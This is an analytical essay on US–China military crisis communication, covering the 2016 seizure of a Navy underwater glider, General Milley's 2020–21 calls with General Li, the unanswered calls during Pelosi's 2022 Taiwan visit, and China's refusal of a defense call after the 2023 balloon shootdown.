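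The *Bowditch*, a survey ship with a civilian crew, had stopped about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines to pick up two gliders. A Chinese submarine rescue ship, number 510, approached, lowered a small boat and took one of them. The *Bowditch* carried some small arms, but nobody fired.

The Americans called the Chinese ship on the bridge-to-bridge radio and asked for the glider back. The Chinese crew acknowledged the call but ignored the request, according to the Pentagon's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Incident* (Small Wars Journal, 2016). As the ship sailed away, someone on board radioed, "We are returning to normal operations" (Cronk, *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*, 2016). As with the *Cowpens* three years earlier, the radio worked but did not change what the Chinese ship did.

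### Who talked to whom

Dates in the table are local to whoever acted. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter.

| Date (2016) | Event | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December, afternoon | The *Bowditch* asks for the glider | Ship's radio |
| Night of 15–16 December | Washington protests formally | Diplomatic |
| 16 December | The Pentagon makes the seizure public | Press |
| 17 December | China's foreign ministry confirms that the two militaries are discussing it | Military; announced to the press |
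| 17 December | Each side announces that China will return the glider | Talks between officials; announced to the press |
| 19 December | Officials are still settling the time and details | Military and diplomatic |
| 20 December, midday | Ship 510 hands the glider to the American destroyer *Mustin* | At sea |

The Chinese boat took the glider early on Thursday, Washington time. On Friday a Pentagon spokesman, Captain Jeff Davis, told reporters that the United States had issued a formal complaint overnight and that he knew of no response yet. If he meant Thursday night, the protest reached Beijing during Friday, roughly a day after the seizure, so the United States caused part of the delay. Embassy staff or attachés may have spoken to Chinese officials sooner. Governments normally deliver such complaints through their embassies, but the Pentagon's press secretary, Peter Cook, mentioned only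 "appropriate government-to-government channels".

Beijing had responded by Saturday, though nobody has published the hour. Global Times, a party newspaper, quoted an unnamed military official who expected the matter to be "resolved smoothly", according to RSIS's *China says 'appropriately' handling seizure of US navy drone* (2016). A few hours later, the foreign ministry said the two sides were handling it through military channels. The Pentagon then announced that "direct engagement with Chinese authorities" had "secured an understanding" that China would return the glider, according to DW's *China discusses drone seizure with US* (2016). So, not counting the radio exchange, the two governments made first contact and agreed on the outcome within about two days.

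China's defense ministry confirmed the return late on Saturday but complained about the publicity. Its spokesman, Yang Yujun, regretted that the Americans had chosen to "dramatize the issue" while the two sides were talking, which he called inappropriate and unhelpful to a settlement, according to Xinhua's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016). The Pentagon had kept quiet for more than a day before its announcement on Friday. Beijing's promise to return the glider came about a day after that announcement, which weakens Yang's complaint. The publicity may have hurried the decision, though the talks could have produced the same result without it.

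Donald Trump, then president-elect, made the officials' work harder. He had already angered Beijing by speaking on the phone to Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, on 2 December and saying afterwards that he did not feel "bound by a one-China policy". On the Saturday after the seizure, he posted that China had stolen the drone in an "unpresidented act". About eleven hours later, after China had agreed to return it, he posted that the United States should tell China to keep it.

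The officials kept negotiating despite Trump's posts, which did not bind them because he would not take office for another month. On Monday Cook told reporters that they were still working on the "details and timing" of the return. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, rejected the word "stolen" and said the two countries were using "unimpeded military channels", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *U.S., China Still Negotiating Return of 'Illegally' Seized Undersea Drone*.

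The two governments gave different dates for the handover. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Return* (2016) gives 19 December, while the Chinese ministry gave midday on 20 December, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Returns Drone*. Both are probably right, because midday on the 20th in Beijing was 11 p.m. on the 19th in Washington.

### Was the defense telephone link used?

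The two militaries probably did not use their hotline to arrange the drone's return. Pacific Forum concluded in 2022 that it appeared not to have been used, and Freeman and McFarland wrote in 2026 that it "seems not to have been". Neither government has settled the matter. The phrases "military channels" and "military-to-military conversations" could refer to attachés, ordinary phone calls, email or a staff call on the hotline.

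A call between the defense ministers is much less likely than a call between staff. Both governments publicized the ministers' first call in 2008. If the defense secretary had called his counterpart in December 2016, Cook would have had good reason to mention it, because critics were accusing the Obama administration of weakness.

The ministers would also probably have added little, because staff could settle whether China would return the glider, and then where and when. The *Impeccable* had faced mostly civilian vessels in 2009, but the ship that took the glider belonged to the PLA Navy, so once PLA officers agreed to return it, the PLA could do so itself.

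### Why it took days

Nobody died in the 2016 seizure, and China detained no one. In the 2001 EP-3 incident, a Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days while the two governments negotiated the wording of a letter.

Neither side had much reason to fight over the glider itself. Davis said it was clearly marked and that the Navy would like it back, but it contained no secrets worth a confrontation, and China could learn little by keeping it. gCaptain's *Outrage Aside, U.S. Has Few Reasons to Escalate China Drone Spat* argued at the time that escalation was unlikely because the drones were common and unsophisticated and Beijing's response was muted.

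Beijing also chose an explanation that made returning the glider the natural next step. Yang said that a Chinese naval lifeboat had found an "unidentified device" and examined it to protect passing ships, and that China had decided to return it after identifying it as American. Hua compared this to picking something up in the street and having to find out whose it is before giving it back.

This explanation is hard to believe. The glider's owners were within 500 yards and asking for it by radio, so the Chinese crew could not have had much doubt about whose it was. But the explanation allowed Beijing to return the glider without admitting a mistake. Washington did not have to endorse it and kept calling the seizure unlawful. Neither government signed anything or apologized.

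Beijing did not justify the seizure with a legal claim, which helped. Yang's statement, as Xinhua reported it, places the glider only in "the waters of the South China Sea". *Water Wars* reports that the defense ministry placed the incident "within Chinese waters", but in the statement that phrase describes American surveillance in general. Chinese media went further than the ministry. Xinhua's own opening sentence calls the waters China's, and a People's Daily editorial claimed "jurisdictional waters".

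*United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone* (2017), a note in an international law journal, found that none of the Chinese government's statements claimed jurisdiction over the spot where it seized the glider. The spot was outside even the "nine-dash line" that China draws around its claims in the South China Sea. Beijing might have argued that the spot lay in an exclusive economic zone around Scarborough Shoal, a reef that China claims. But an international tribunal had ruled in July 2016 that the shoal is a rock, which entitles its owner to only 12 nautical miles of territorial sea. Because Beijing had not claimed jurisdiction, it could return the glider without giving up a claim. In the *Impeccable* case, by contrast, it had insisted that the American ship needed its permission to be there.

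Finally, the two governments were on speaking terms. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had met twice since September, and the annual trade talks had gone ahead in Washington, according to Pacific Forum (2017). Beijing had not suspended military contacts, as it had over the Taiwan arms sale in 2008. These contacts probably explain how quickly officials arranged the return, but not why Beijing was willing to return the glider. Its low value and the absence of casualties seem to explain that better.

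### Did the seizure cost Beijing anything?

If the purpose was to recover the glider and avoid a confrontation, ordinary diplomacy succeeded. The United States got the glider back near where China had seized it and gave up nothing in return. An American defense official told the Washington Post that the administration was glad to have the drone back and "put this behind us". A writer at Mother Jones defended the restraint and was tired of hearing that allies worried whenever the United States declined to start a war.

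Critics asked what would stop Beijing from doing it again. Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation called the American response "tepid" and thought Beijing was trying to set a "new normal" before Trump took office. Senator John McCain said such behavior would continue until it met a strong response. The New York Times' *Muted U.S. Response to China's Seizure of Drone Worries Asian Allies* (2016) reported similar worries among Asian diplomats and noted that Washington had not even sent a destroyer to the spot.

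The Navy had reacted more strongly in the past. In March 2001 a Chinese frigate confronted the same ship, the *Bowditch*, in China's exclusive economic zone. The United States protested and later sent the *Bowditch* back with an armed escort. In 2009 a destroyer escorted the *Impeccable*. In 2016, by contrast, a destroyer came to collect the glider.

Other governments also put little pressure on Beijing. Japan's chief cabinet secretary asked China to explain its legal basis, and Beijing criticized Tokyo for getting involved. The glider had been in the exclusive economic zone of the Philippines. The Philippine defense secretary, Delfin Lorenzana, was troubled, but he also thought Manila might one day require the Americans to say what they were doing there. On the Saturday that China promised to return the glider, the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, said he would set aside the tribunal's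 ruling against China.

Observers disagreed about what Beijing wanted from the seizure, which makes it hard to judge whether it gained anything. Bonnie Glaser of CSIS took it as a signal to Trump that he could not challenge China's core interests without consequences. Wong (2016), in *China returns U.S. underwater drone seized in South China Sea*, quotes a Beijing professor, Xiong Zhiyong, who read the return as part of the same message because it showed that China preferred to settle such issues by consultation. Wu Shicun, who advised the Chinese government on the South China Sea, thought the message was about underwater spying. A Hong Kong security analyst suggested that the PLA saw the glider as a threat to its nuclear submarines.

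If any of these readings is right, Beijing had no need to keep the glider after making its point, and the diplomats deserve less credit for its quick return. But the readings assume that someone in authority ordered the seizure, which no one has shown. Glaser called it her guess. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James also thought it unlikely that junior sailors would do such a thing on their own, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A week after the seizure, the Pentagon was still trying to work out whether the ship's crew or officials in Beijing had made the decision. When reporters asked Hua whether the seizure was a misjudgment or an order from above, she criticized people who "over-read" the incident.

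The critics are therefore right that Beijing faced almost no consequences, although a stronger response might have turned a dispute over a $150,000 glider into a larger one. The diplomats were good at arranging the handover, but after several days of "unimpeded" talks the Pentagon still did not know who had ordered the seizure. Similarly, it had not known in 2009 whether Beijing had approved the harassment of the *Impeccable*. Cook said the United States would keep investigating and raise anything further with China through diplomatic talks and the maritime consultative agreement. *US criticism of drone retrieval 'unreasonable'* (Zhang, 2016) reports that on the day of the handover, Hua blamed the incident on American surveillance and again asked the United States to stop it.

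## When has a crisis call been answered?

The clearest success on the defense telephone link came in the autumn of 2020, when Beijing feared that President Donald Trump would start a conflict with China to help win re-election. On 30 October, four days before the vote, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told General Li Zuocheng, chief of the PLA's Joint Staff Department, that no attack was coming. They spoke again on 8 January 2021, this time at the PLA's request. The danger both times was a mistaken belief in Beijing, not a collision or shooting, so there is no incident from which to measure the delay.

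### An exercise in California

Relations were already poor. In July each government had ordered the other to close a consulate, and American bombers flew near southern China about a third more often in 2020 than in earlier years, according to the South China Morning Post's *China feared US was trying to provoke a reaction*. Milley later gave Congress a memo and timeline, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, in which he writes that in August several Chinese scholars were alarmed that the Trump administration might provoke a conflict to win the election.

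In September the US Air Force practiced an island assault in California using Reaper drones. Some airmen wore patches showing a drone over a red silhouette of China. After Air Force Magazine published a photograph of them, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the patches "an extremely arrogant provocation" and repeated speculation that Trump might create a military crisis. Responsible Statecraft's *Were the US and China really on the brink of war* (2021) traces the rumors to this exercise and warns that Global Times often goes beyond the official line.

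The editorial is therefore weak evidence of what China's leaders believed, but PLA officers also raised the matter directly. According to Milley, they said in mid-September that the leadership was worried about a plot, and in mid-October they accused the United States of preparing to attack Chinese interests in the South China Sea. On 21 October, foreign media reported that all five PLA theater commands were on high alert.

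### How the message went back and forth

The fear also reached Washington through Track II, the unofficial talks between former officials, retired officers and scholars. Freeman and McFarland give these talks part of the credit for the success because the talks conveyed Chinese concerns to American defense officials. They do not name the group involved.

*Avoiding a Taiwan Crisis* (Daniels 2020) describes one such meeting, held by the National Committee on American Foreign Policy that October. Participants from mainland China said they were seriously worried that Trump might provoke a war. The Americans replied that a war would not help him win. Daniels does not say that anyone reported this worry to the Pentagon, but Milley's timeline includes entries on what Chinese scholars were saying, so remarks of this kind did reach his staff. Since the PLA was complaining too, Track II probably made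 the official warnings more believable rather than revealing something new.

American officials have also used Track II to send questions to the Chinese side. In November 2023, a week before President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping, Pentagon and White House officials asked a group of retired American officers to sound out their Chinese counterparts in Beijing, according to The Wire China (2024).

In October 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper first ordered a less senior official to respond. Chad Sbragia, the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for China, addressed the fear with a PLA counterpart on 20 October, according to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2021). Two days later Esper told Milley to contact Li. Milley's staff passed the request to the defense attaché's office in Beijing on 26 October, and the generals spoke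 on 30 October.

In between, the crisis communications working group met for the first time, by video on 28 and 29 October. The two sides agreed on the need for quick communication during a crisis, regular contact at other times and a way to review a crisis afterwards. Defense officials had agreed in Beijing in January to strengthen crisis mechanisms, according to the US Department of Defense's *U.S.–PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2020), and Esper and Defense Minister Wei Fenghe repeated the aim in August, according to the Pentagon's account of their call, so the group was not created because of the war scare. But it met amid rumors of an American attack, as RSIS's *China-US Tension* (2020) notes, and gave the Pentagon another chance to talk to the PLA. The meeting did not lead to Milley's call, which he had already requested.

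On 29 October, Chinese defense ministry spokesman Wu Qian said that Esper had "specifically clarified" through military and diplomatic channels that Washington did not intend to create a crisis. Beijing had therefore received the main reassurance and made it public a day before Milley spoke to Li.

### What Milley told Li

Milley described the calls under oath in September 2021, at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan*. He said intelligence had led American officials to believe the Chinese were worried about an attack, that he was certain Trump did not intend one, and that Esper had directed him to tell Li so. His message was to stay calm: "We are not going to attack you."

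Eight people sat in on the October call, and Milley reported on it within 30 minutes after it ended. Only the two generals appear on screen during these calls, but Milley writes that his State Department adviser and his directors for intelligence and for strategy routinely take part. The Pentagon's yearly guidance was to make contacts with China routine, and Milley and Li had agreed in 2019 to speak every quarter.

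*Peril*, a 2021 book by the Washington Post journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, gives a more controversial version, quoted in The Washington Times (2021). In it, Milley told Li that if the United States were going to attack, "I'm going to call you ahead of time," and Li answered that he would take Milley at his word.

### The call that Beijing requested

One call did not end the worry, according to an unnamed military source in the South China Morning Post. Milley wanted a second call before 20 November, and on 3 November his staff requested one for the 18th. That call did not take place, and Milley does not say whether the PLA declined the request or did not answer it.

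On 9 November, Trump dismissed Esper, whom the PLA considered professional and reliable. Later that month Rear Admiral Michael Studeman, the intelligence chief of the US command in the Pacific, made an unannounced visit to Taiwan. According to the same source, the PLA wondered whether some officers in the Pentagon supported a plot by Trump. It complained to the American attachés in Beijing, and Li's subordinates sent a messenger to the US consulate general in Hong Kong.

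In mid-December the PLA skipped a routine safety meeting under the maritime consultative agreement, and US Indo-Pacific Command publicized its absence in *PLA a 'No-Show' for Operational Maritime and Aviation Safety Dialogue* (2020). But on 31 December the PLA asked for a video call with Milley, the most senior American officer, and offered two dates. It evidently wanted to know what the United States intended more than it wanted to discuss safe distances at sea.

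The two staffs scheduled the call for 8 January. Sbragia spoke to Major General Huang Xueping, of the PLA's foreign-contacts office, on 6 January, and Milley and Li spoke two days later, eight days after the PLA's request. The PLA had asked for the call almost a week before the 6 January attack on the US Capitol, although people often connect the two. The attack may still have made Li more anxious to hear from Milley.

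This time eleven people sat in on the call. Milley told the Senate that he informed Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, shortly afterwards, and then briefed the acting defense secretary, Christopher Miller. *Peril* also reports that Milley urged the American commander in the Pacific to cancel an exercise that China might find provocative. If so, he backed up the reassurance by changing what American forces did.

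It is hard to say how much the calls achieved. Milley's timeline ends on 30 January, with reports that the PLA was reducing its readiness. But Trump, whom Beijing had feared, had left office ten days earlier. Tian Shichen, who directs a military law center in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that the calls had helped both sides keep control of their front-line troops.

### Did Beijing really fear an attack?

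When the calls became public in September 2021, *Peril* described them as "secret". House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) demanded the transcripts and questioned Milley's respect for the chain of command. The calls dominated a Senate hearing on Afghanistan, according to DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021). The next day Milley denied to a House committee that he would have betrayed a real plan, saying "I'm not going to tip off any enemy" (Task & Purpose, 2021).

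Several of Trump's senior officials disputed the reason for the calls. John Ratcliffe, who had been director of national intelligence, said there was "no concerning intelligence that merited a call". Pompeo and the national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, had not heard of any either, according to people who worked with them. James Fanell, a retired intelligence chief of the Navy's Pacific Fleet, said the usual warning signs did not support the idea that China was afraid. The Washington Times, which collected these objections, suggested that Milley had mistaken Chinese propaganda for fear.

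Chinese officials and scholars certainly expressed the fear. Daniels recorded it in December 2020, nine months before the controversy, and Wu had referred to the rumors in public. It is less clear whether China's leaders believed the rumors. The South China Morning Post reported that the military did, but its sources are anonymous. The Pentagon's 2021 report says Beijing saw a significant threat and calls its concerns "erroneous". Beijing could also have been anxious enough to raise its readiness without showing the signs of imminent war that Fanell was looking for.

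Milley has a good answer to the charge that he acted alone, since Esper ordered the first call and the Pentagon's civilian staff helped arrange the second. The complaint that the White House did not know about the war scare is harder to dismiss, because the conversations with Pompeo and Meadows that Milley described to the Senate took place after the January call, not in October.

### Why the calls went through

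The PLA had a reason to talk, because it thought an attack might be close and Milley could tell it something about American plans. Freeman and McFarland make the same point in contrasting this case with Beijing's refusal to talk after the 2023 balloon incident. Milley also asked nothing of Li, who could listen, thank him and report to his superiors without making a concession or needing their decision during the call.

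Li and Milley were also suitable counterparts. Both were professional soldiers at the top of a joint staff, and they had met in Beijing in 2016 and held two video calls before October 2020. By contrast, the PLA dealt with five American defense secretaries or acting secretaries in Trump's four years, which Zhou Chenming, a Beijing researcher, thought must have been frustrating.

Neither government was blaming the other for an incident, so Li did not have to defend anything the PLA had done. The two sides were quarrelling publicly that autumn over Taiwan, the South China Sea and COVID-19, but the calls did not depend on settling those disputes.

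The calls were also private, so neither general had to perform for an audience, and a Chinese officer could accept an American assurance without appearing to have begged for it. But Beijing was willing to publicize Esper's assurance, which made the United States look like the side with something to explain. Beijing may have cared less about secrecy than about how the contact would look.

All these conditions were present in October, so that call alone can't show which mattered most. By the January call, Esper had gone and the American command had just embarrassed the PLA in public over the safety meeting, yet the PLA still asked to talk. Its fear of an attack was therefore probably the strongest reason.

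### Other answered calls

Defense and military officials have talked at other tense times. The table includes the calls already described, for comparison.

| Date | Who spoke | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2020 | Esper and Wei | Two weeks after the consulate closures |
| 20 October 2020 | Sbragia and a PLA counterpart | Chinese fear of an attack |
| 30 October 2020 | Milley and Li | The same fear, four days before the election |
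| 8 January 2021 | Milley and Li | The PLA asks for the call |
| 27 August 2021 | Deputy Assistant Secretary Michael Chase and Huang | First military contact on managing risk under Biden |
| 7 July 2022 | Milley and Li | Weeks before Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan |
| 21 December 2023 | General CQ Brown and General Liu Zhenli | Brown's first call with Liu as chairman |
| April 2024 | Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and Admiral Dong Jun | After defense talks had resumed |

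The August 2020 call may have had a practical effect. An unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that soon after the call, Beijing ordered troops in the South China Sea not to fire the first shot. The newspaper reported that Wei called Esper on 8 August, but Milley's timeline shows Esper calling Wei on 6 August. Milley's version is more likely to be right because it comes from a dated official record.

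The August 2021 call ended seven months without military contact, according to CCAS's *First military contact between US and China took place on August 27*. The two officials who spoke ranked well below minister. That month, the Carnegie Endowment (2021) described Beijing as less enthusiastic about military relations than about dialogue in general.

In July 2022 Milley told Li that the PLA should discuss better crisis communications, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2022). A few weeks later, during Pelosi's visit, he could not reach his counterpart, so a recent conversation did not guarantee another. The later calls helped restore contact. In a call with Liu, Brown brought up resuming regular defense talks, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2023), and Austin and Dong spoke after those talks had restarted, according to the US Department of Defense's *Readout of Secretary of Defense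 Lloyd J. Austin III's Call*.

All the documented calls in the table took place during periods of tension or recovery, and none came within hours of a collision or a shooting. Milley writes that the calls he requested took days or weeks to arrange, so even the successful calls were more like appointments than emergency calls.

### Why successes stay quiet

Milley's staff issued a press release about his first call with Li, in December 2019, but his timeline lists no press releases for their calls in October 2020 and January 2021. Announcing the October call would have told Americans, days before they voted, that China thought their president might start a war. The public learned of that call more than ten months later, and only because two journalists reported it in a book.

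Even well-informed people did not know that the two militaries were still talking. In December 2020 Daniels wrote of a "total cut-off of communication" between Washington and Beijing in the second half of the year, although the militaries had used the link at least three times since August. It is also uncertain how often Milley and Li spoke in 2020. The Pentagon's 2021 report says three times, while Milley lists only calls in April and October.

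The public record probably understates how often the link has worked, though nobody outside the two governments can say by how much. When Beijing refuses a call, the caller can gain by saying so, because the refusal makes Beijing look irresponsible. Publicizing a successful call brings less benefit and may lose the other side's trust. A call that prevents a fight also leaves no damaged ship or missing pilot for reporters to ask about.

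## What happened when Washington called in August 2022 and February 2023?

In August 2022, less than a month after General Mark Milley's video call with Li Zuocheng, senior PLA officers stopped returning American calls. That week, Nancy Pelosi became the first Speaker of the House to visit Taiwan since 1997. In February 2023, China's defense minister refused to speak to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin about the balloon that an American fighter had shot down. Beijing explained that refusal, but it apparently left the 2022 calls unanswered.

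### The calls in the week of Pelosi's visit

Both governments had used the defense telephone link earlier that year. In April 2022, almost 15 months after taking office, Austin used it to speak to Defense Minister Wei Fenghe for the first time. The Pentagon had wanted him to speak to General Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission who had more say over operations than Wei, but Beijing insisted on the protocol of pairing the secretary with the minister, according to the Los Angeles Times (2022). Austin and Wei met in June. On 28 July President Joe Biden spoke to Xi Jinping, and a White House (2022) briefing that day listed recent conversations between the two countries' security advisers, top diplomats, defense chiefs and senior generals.

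The two governments were also in touch privately. For *The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*, a joint American and Chinese study, Scobell, Shao and colleagues (2025) interviewed more than a dozen policymakers and analysts in the United States and about as many in China. One American described an "almost daily rhythm" of meetings and messages.

All this contact did not produce a shared understanding, even among well-informed people. Biden and Xi discussed Taiwan directly on 28 July, five days before Pelosi landed. Some of the Chinese interviewees thought the two presidents would not have spoken unless they had already agreed that she would stay away. The American interviewees disagreed among themselves about whether Biden had made it clear that he would not stop her.

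Pelosi landed in Taipei late on 2 August and left the next day. About 40 minutes after she arrived, the PLA announced exercises around the island, and on 4 August it fired ballistic missiles. Politico, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Austin and Milley tried to reach their counterparts that week and heard nothing back (relayed in the South China Morning Post's *China ‘justified’ in cancelling defence talks with US*). Neither government has said how many calls there were or on which days, so outsiders can't tell how long the Americans waited.

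No published account describes Chinese officials refusing the calls. Politico's sources said that the officials did not return them, and the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip* reported that the Chinese side did not answer. China's defense ministry did not confirm the story. *China's Defense Ministry defends cancellation of military talks* (Jiang, 2022) reported that the ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, said on 8 August that "communication needs sincerity" and accused Washington of creating crises in the name of managing them. The state broadcaster CGTN's (2022) coverage of his remarks mentioned the American reports of unanswered calls and quoted no denial.

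### What Beijing cancelled and what it left open

On 5 August, China announced eight measures in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled three military contacts: a talk between theater commanders, the defense policy coordination talks, and the meetings under the maritime consultative agreement. It suspended cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal help in criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate change. The two sides had held the policy talks yearly since 2005, and Beijing had never called them off before. It had skipped maritime meetings several times, most recently in 2020.

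Beijing's cancellation of the theater commanders' talk, the first item on the list, may have mattered less than it seemed, because the Americans had apparently been requesting that conversation since 2021 and had never had it. China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* translates the Chinese text as referring to a phone call. Semafor's *Beijing and DC's military honchos aren't talking, and that's worrying* reports that Admiral John Aquilino, the American commander in the Pacific, said the following March that he had tried to contact PLA commanders every month for a year and a half without a reply.

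None of Beijing's eight measures mentioned the presidential link or the defense telephone link. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, said that Beijing had cut the lower-level, more scripted dialogues but that the high-level ones remained, including the channel between Biden and Xi and the one between their senior foreign policy advisers, Jake Sullivan and Yang Jiechi (Xue, 2022, *US, China Trade Accusations Over Beijing’s Military Action Around Taiwan*). On 12 August Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy at the White House, confirmed that some lines were open and called on Beijing to reopen the others (White House, 2022). He also said that Biden and Xi had told their staffs in July to arrange an in-person meeting.

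The embassies were the fastest channel. China's foreign ministry made first contact about the visit by summoning the American ambassador, Nicholas Burns, on the night Pelosi landed. The White House summoned China's ambassador, Qin Gang, on 4 August to condemn the exercises.

### Did the unanswered calls matter?

Washington did not need a call to find out what the PLA would do. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 8 August that "nothing that China has done has surprised us", because American officials had predicted the live-fire exercises before the trip (Department of Defense, *USD (Policy) Dr. Kahl Press Conference*). He said Beijing had manufactured the crisis. An American interviewee told Scobell and colleagues that Pelosi's aircraft took a route chosen to avoid the PLA, and that Beijing kept its own aircraft away until she had left.

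Two events that week needed an explanation. In one, five Chinese missiles landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone (EEZ). Several of the American interviewees and all of the Chinese ones doubted that Beijing meant this as a signal, and one American wondered whether the PLA's targeting staff had used an inaccurate map. A Chinese general could have told Milley that it was a mistake, but he would have had trouble apologizing for it because Beijing does not recognize the zone, and its foreign ministry said publicly that "Japan's EEZ" did not exist.

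The second event was an American gesture that Beijing missed. On 4 August the White House announced that it had delayed a test of a Minuteman III, a long-range nuclear missile, to avoid raising tensions. Chinese interviewees did not recognize this as a signal until American participants explained it at a Track II meeting. Milley could have explained it in a short call if his Chinese counterpart had answered. This is the best evidence that the unanswered calls did harm, though the harm was modest because Beijing overlooked a reassurance and did not mistake anything for an attack.

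### The balloon's week in the air

Contact had partly recovered by November 2022. Biden and Xi met in Bali and announced that several dialogues Beijing had shut down would resume, though the military talks did not. Austin met Wei in Cambodia the same month and pressed him to improve crisis communications, according to Reuters (*China declined US request for call between defense chiefs after balloon shootdown*). In December, about six weeks before the balloon, a Chinese J-11 fighter flew within 20 feet of an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. Austin asked to talk to Wei and Beijing refused, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

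| Date (2023, Washington) | Event | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | The balloon enters US airspace near the Aleutian Islands | None |
| 1 February | Biden authorizes the military to shoot it down when safe | None |
| 2 February | The Pentagon makes the balloon public | Press |
| 3 February | Secretary of State Antony Blinken postpones his trip and telephones Wang Yi | Diplomatic |
| 4 February | An F-22 shoots the balloon down; Austin's office requests a call | Defense telephone link |
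| 6 February | China complains to the US embassy in Beijing | Diplomatic |
| 7 February | A Chinese diplomat protests in Washington; the Pentagon reveals that Beijing declined the call | Diplomatic; press |
| 9 February | China's defense ministry explains the refusal | Press |

The balloon crossed Alaska and Canada and re-entered the United States over Idaho, according to PACOM. American officials did not tell the public until 2 February, when the Pentagon called reporters to a video briefing at less than an hour's notice, as the Washington Examiner's *China expresses surprise as ‘spy balloon’ floating over Montana casts shadow* (2023) describes.

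Biden's commanders waited to shoot down the balloon because falling debris could have hurt people on the ground. State Department spokesman Ned Price said the military had judged it no threat and had hoped to "flip the script" by learning about the equipment while limiting what the balloon could collect (State Department, 2023). Price linked the balloon to a PLA surveillance program that had reached more than 40 countries. Beijing said it was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course during weather research.

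The two governments discussed the balloon through diplomats before the shootdown. Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman told senators that Washington had made clear to Chinese officials that the balloon was unacceptable, and that Blinken had called Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, on Friday 3 February, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Evaluating U.S.–China Policy in the Era of Strategic Competition* (2024). *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirms the contact. In it, the spokesperson said that Beijing had checked the facts and passed them to the Americans. Neither source dates the first contact, but it came at most six days after the balloon entered American airspace, and the delay was at least partly because Washington chose to watch the balloon first.

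Published accounts mention no request for a call on the defense telephone link during those seven days. The Pentagon says it requested one in the hours after the shootdown, too late to discuss how to handle the balloon.

Blinken postponed his trip to Beijing hours before he was due to leave on the evening of 3 February. Both governments had hoped the meetings there would steady relations. A senior State Department official acknowledged China's statement of regret but called the balloon a clear violation of American sovereignty, according to Washington Examiner's *Blinken postpones Beijing trip following Chinese spy balloon controversy* (2023). Blinken said the balloon had created conditions that would undermine the purpose of the visit, DW's *Blinken postpones China trip over suspected spy balloon* (2023) reported.

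Beijing's first response was mild. Its foreign ministry noted that neither side had formally announced a visit and said that it respected the American decision. It also recalled that the two presidents had agreed in Bali to maintain "contact and communication at all levels". The ministry posted this on the morning of 4 February in Beijing, which was the evening of 3 February in Washington, the day before the F-22 shot down the balloon.

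### A request and a refusal

The F-22 destroyed the balloon with a missile off the coast of South Carolina on Saturday 4 February. Assistant Secretary of Defense Ratner (2023) testified that the Pentagon "immediately" requested a call between Austin and Wei. On Tuesday 7 February the Pentagon's press secretary, Brigadier General Pat Ryder, announced, "Unfortunately, the PRC has declined our request."

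Two days later, Senior Colonel Tan Kefei, a Chinese defense ministry spokesman, said that China "did not accept the U.S. proposal" for a call because the "irresponsible and erroneous" American action had failed to create "a proper atmosphere" for dialogue, according to The Washington Times (2023).

The two governments thus agree that an American office sent a proposal, a Chinese office received it, and someone with authority turned it down. Many retellings instead say that Austin's call rang and nobody picked up. That version comes from Fortune's story about the balloon, which quoted Kristen Gunness's memory of the 2009 *Impeccable* incident, "It just rang". Ratner's remark to senators that the PLA "is not answering that call" reinforced the mistake, as did headlines such as Voice of America's *China Seen Risking Escalation With Spy Balloon Silence*.

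When a Chinese duty officer fails to pick up, the remedy is better staffing or permission to answer, but neither would have changed Wei's reply. The link's terms allowed Beijing to decline. Neither government has said when the refusal reached the Pentagon, so it is unclear how long Beijing took to reply.

Beijing was meanwhile talking to Washington through other channels. It lodged a formal complaint with the American embassy in Beijing on 6 February, according to *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (Ruwitch, 2023). The next day, the senior diplomat at the Chinese embassy in Washington protested to State Department and White House officials. The first contact after the shootdown therefore came within about two days, and Beijing chose which officials to contact and what to raise.

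### Two readings of the refusal

Beijing's case rests on the order of events. It had told the Americans that the airship was civilian and had strayed by accident, but they shot it down anyway and then asked to talk. Fortune reported that Chinese leaders suspect Americans of using hotlines to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. On this reading, a call after the use of force would mainly have served American publicity by letting Washington tell Congress and its allies that the two militaries were handling the matter calmly. Tan did not say this, but Wu had come close in August 2022 when he accused Washington of creating crises in order to manage them.

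A call would also have undercut Beijing's own account. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that China did not want anyone to treat the balloon as a military matter. China's defense minister would have done so by discussing it with the American defense secretary.

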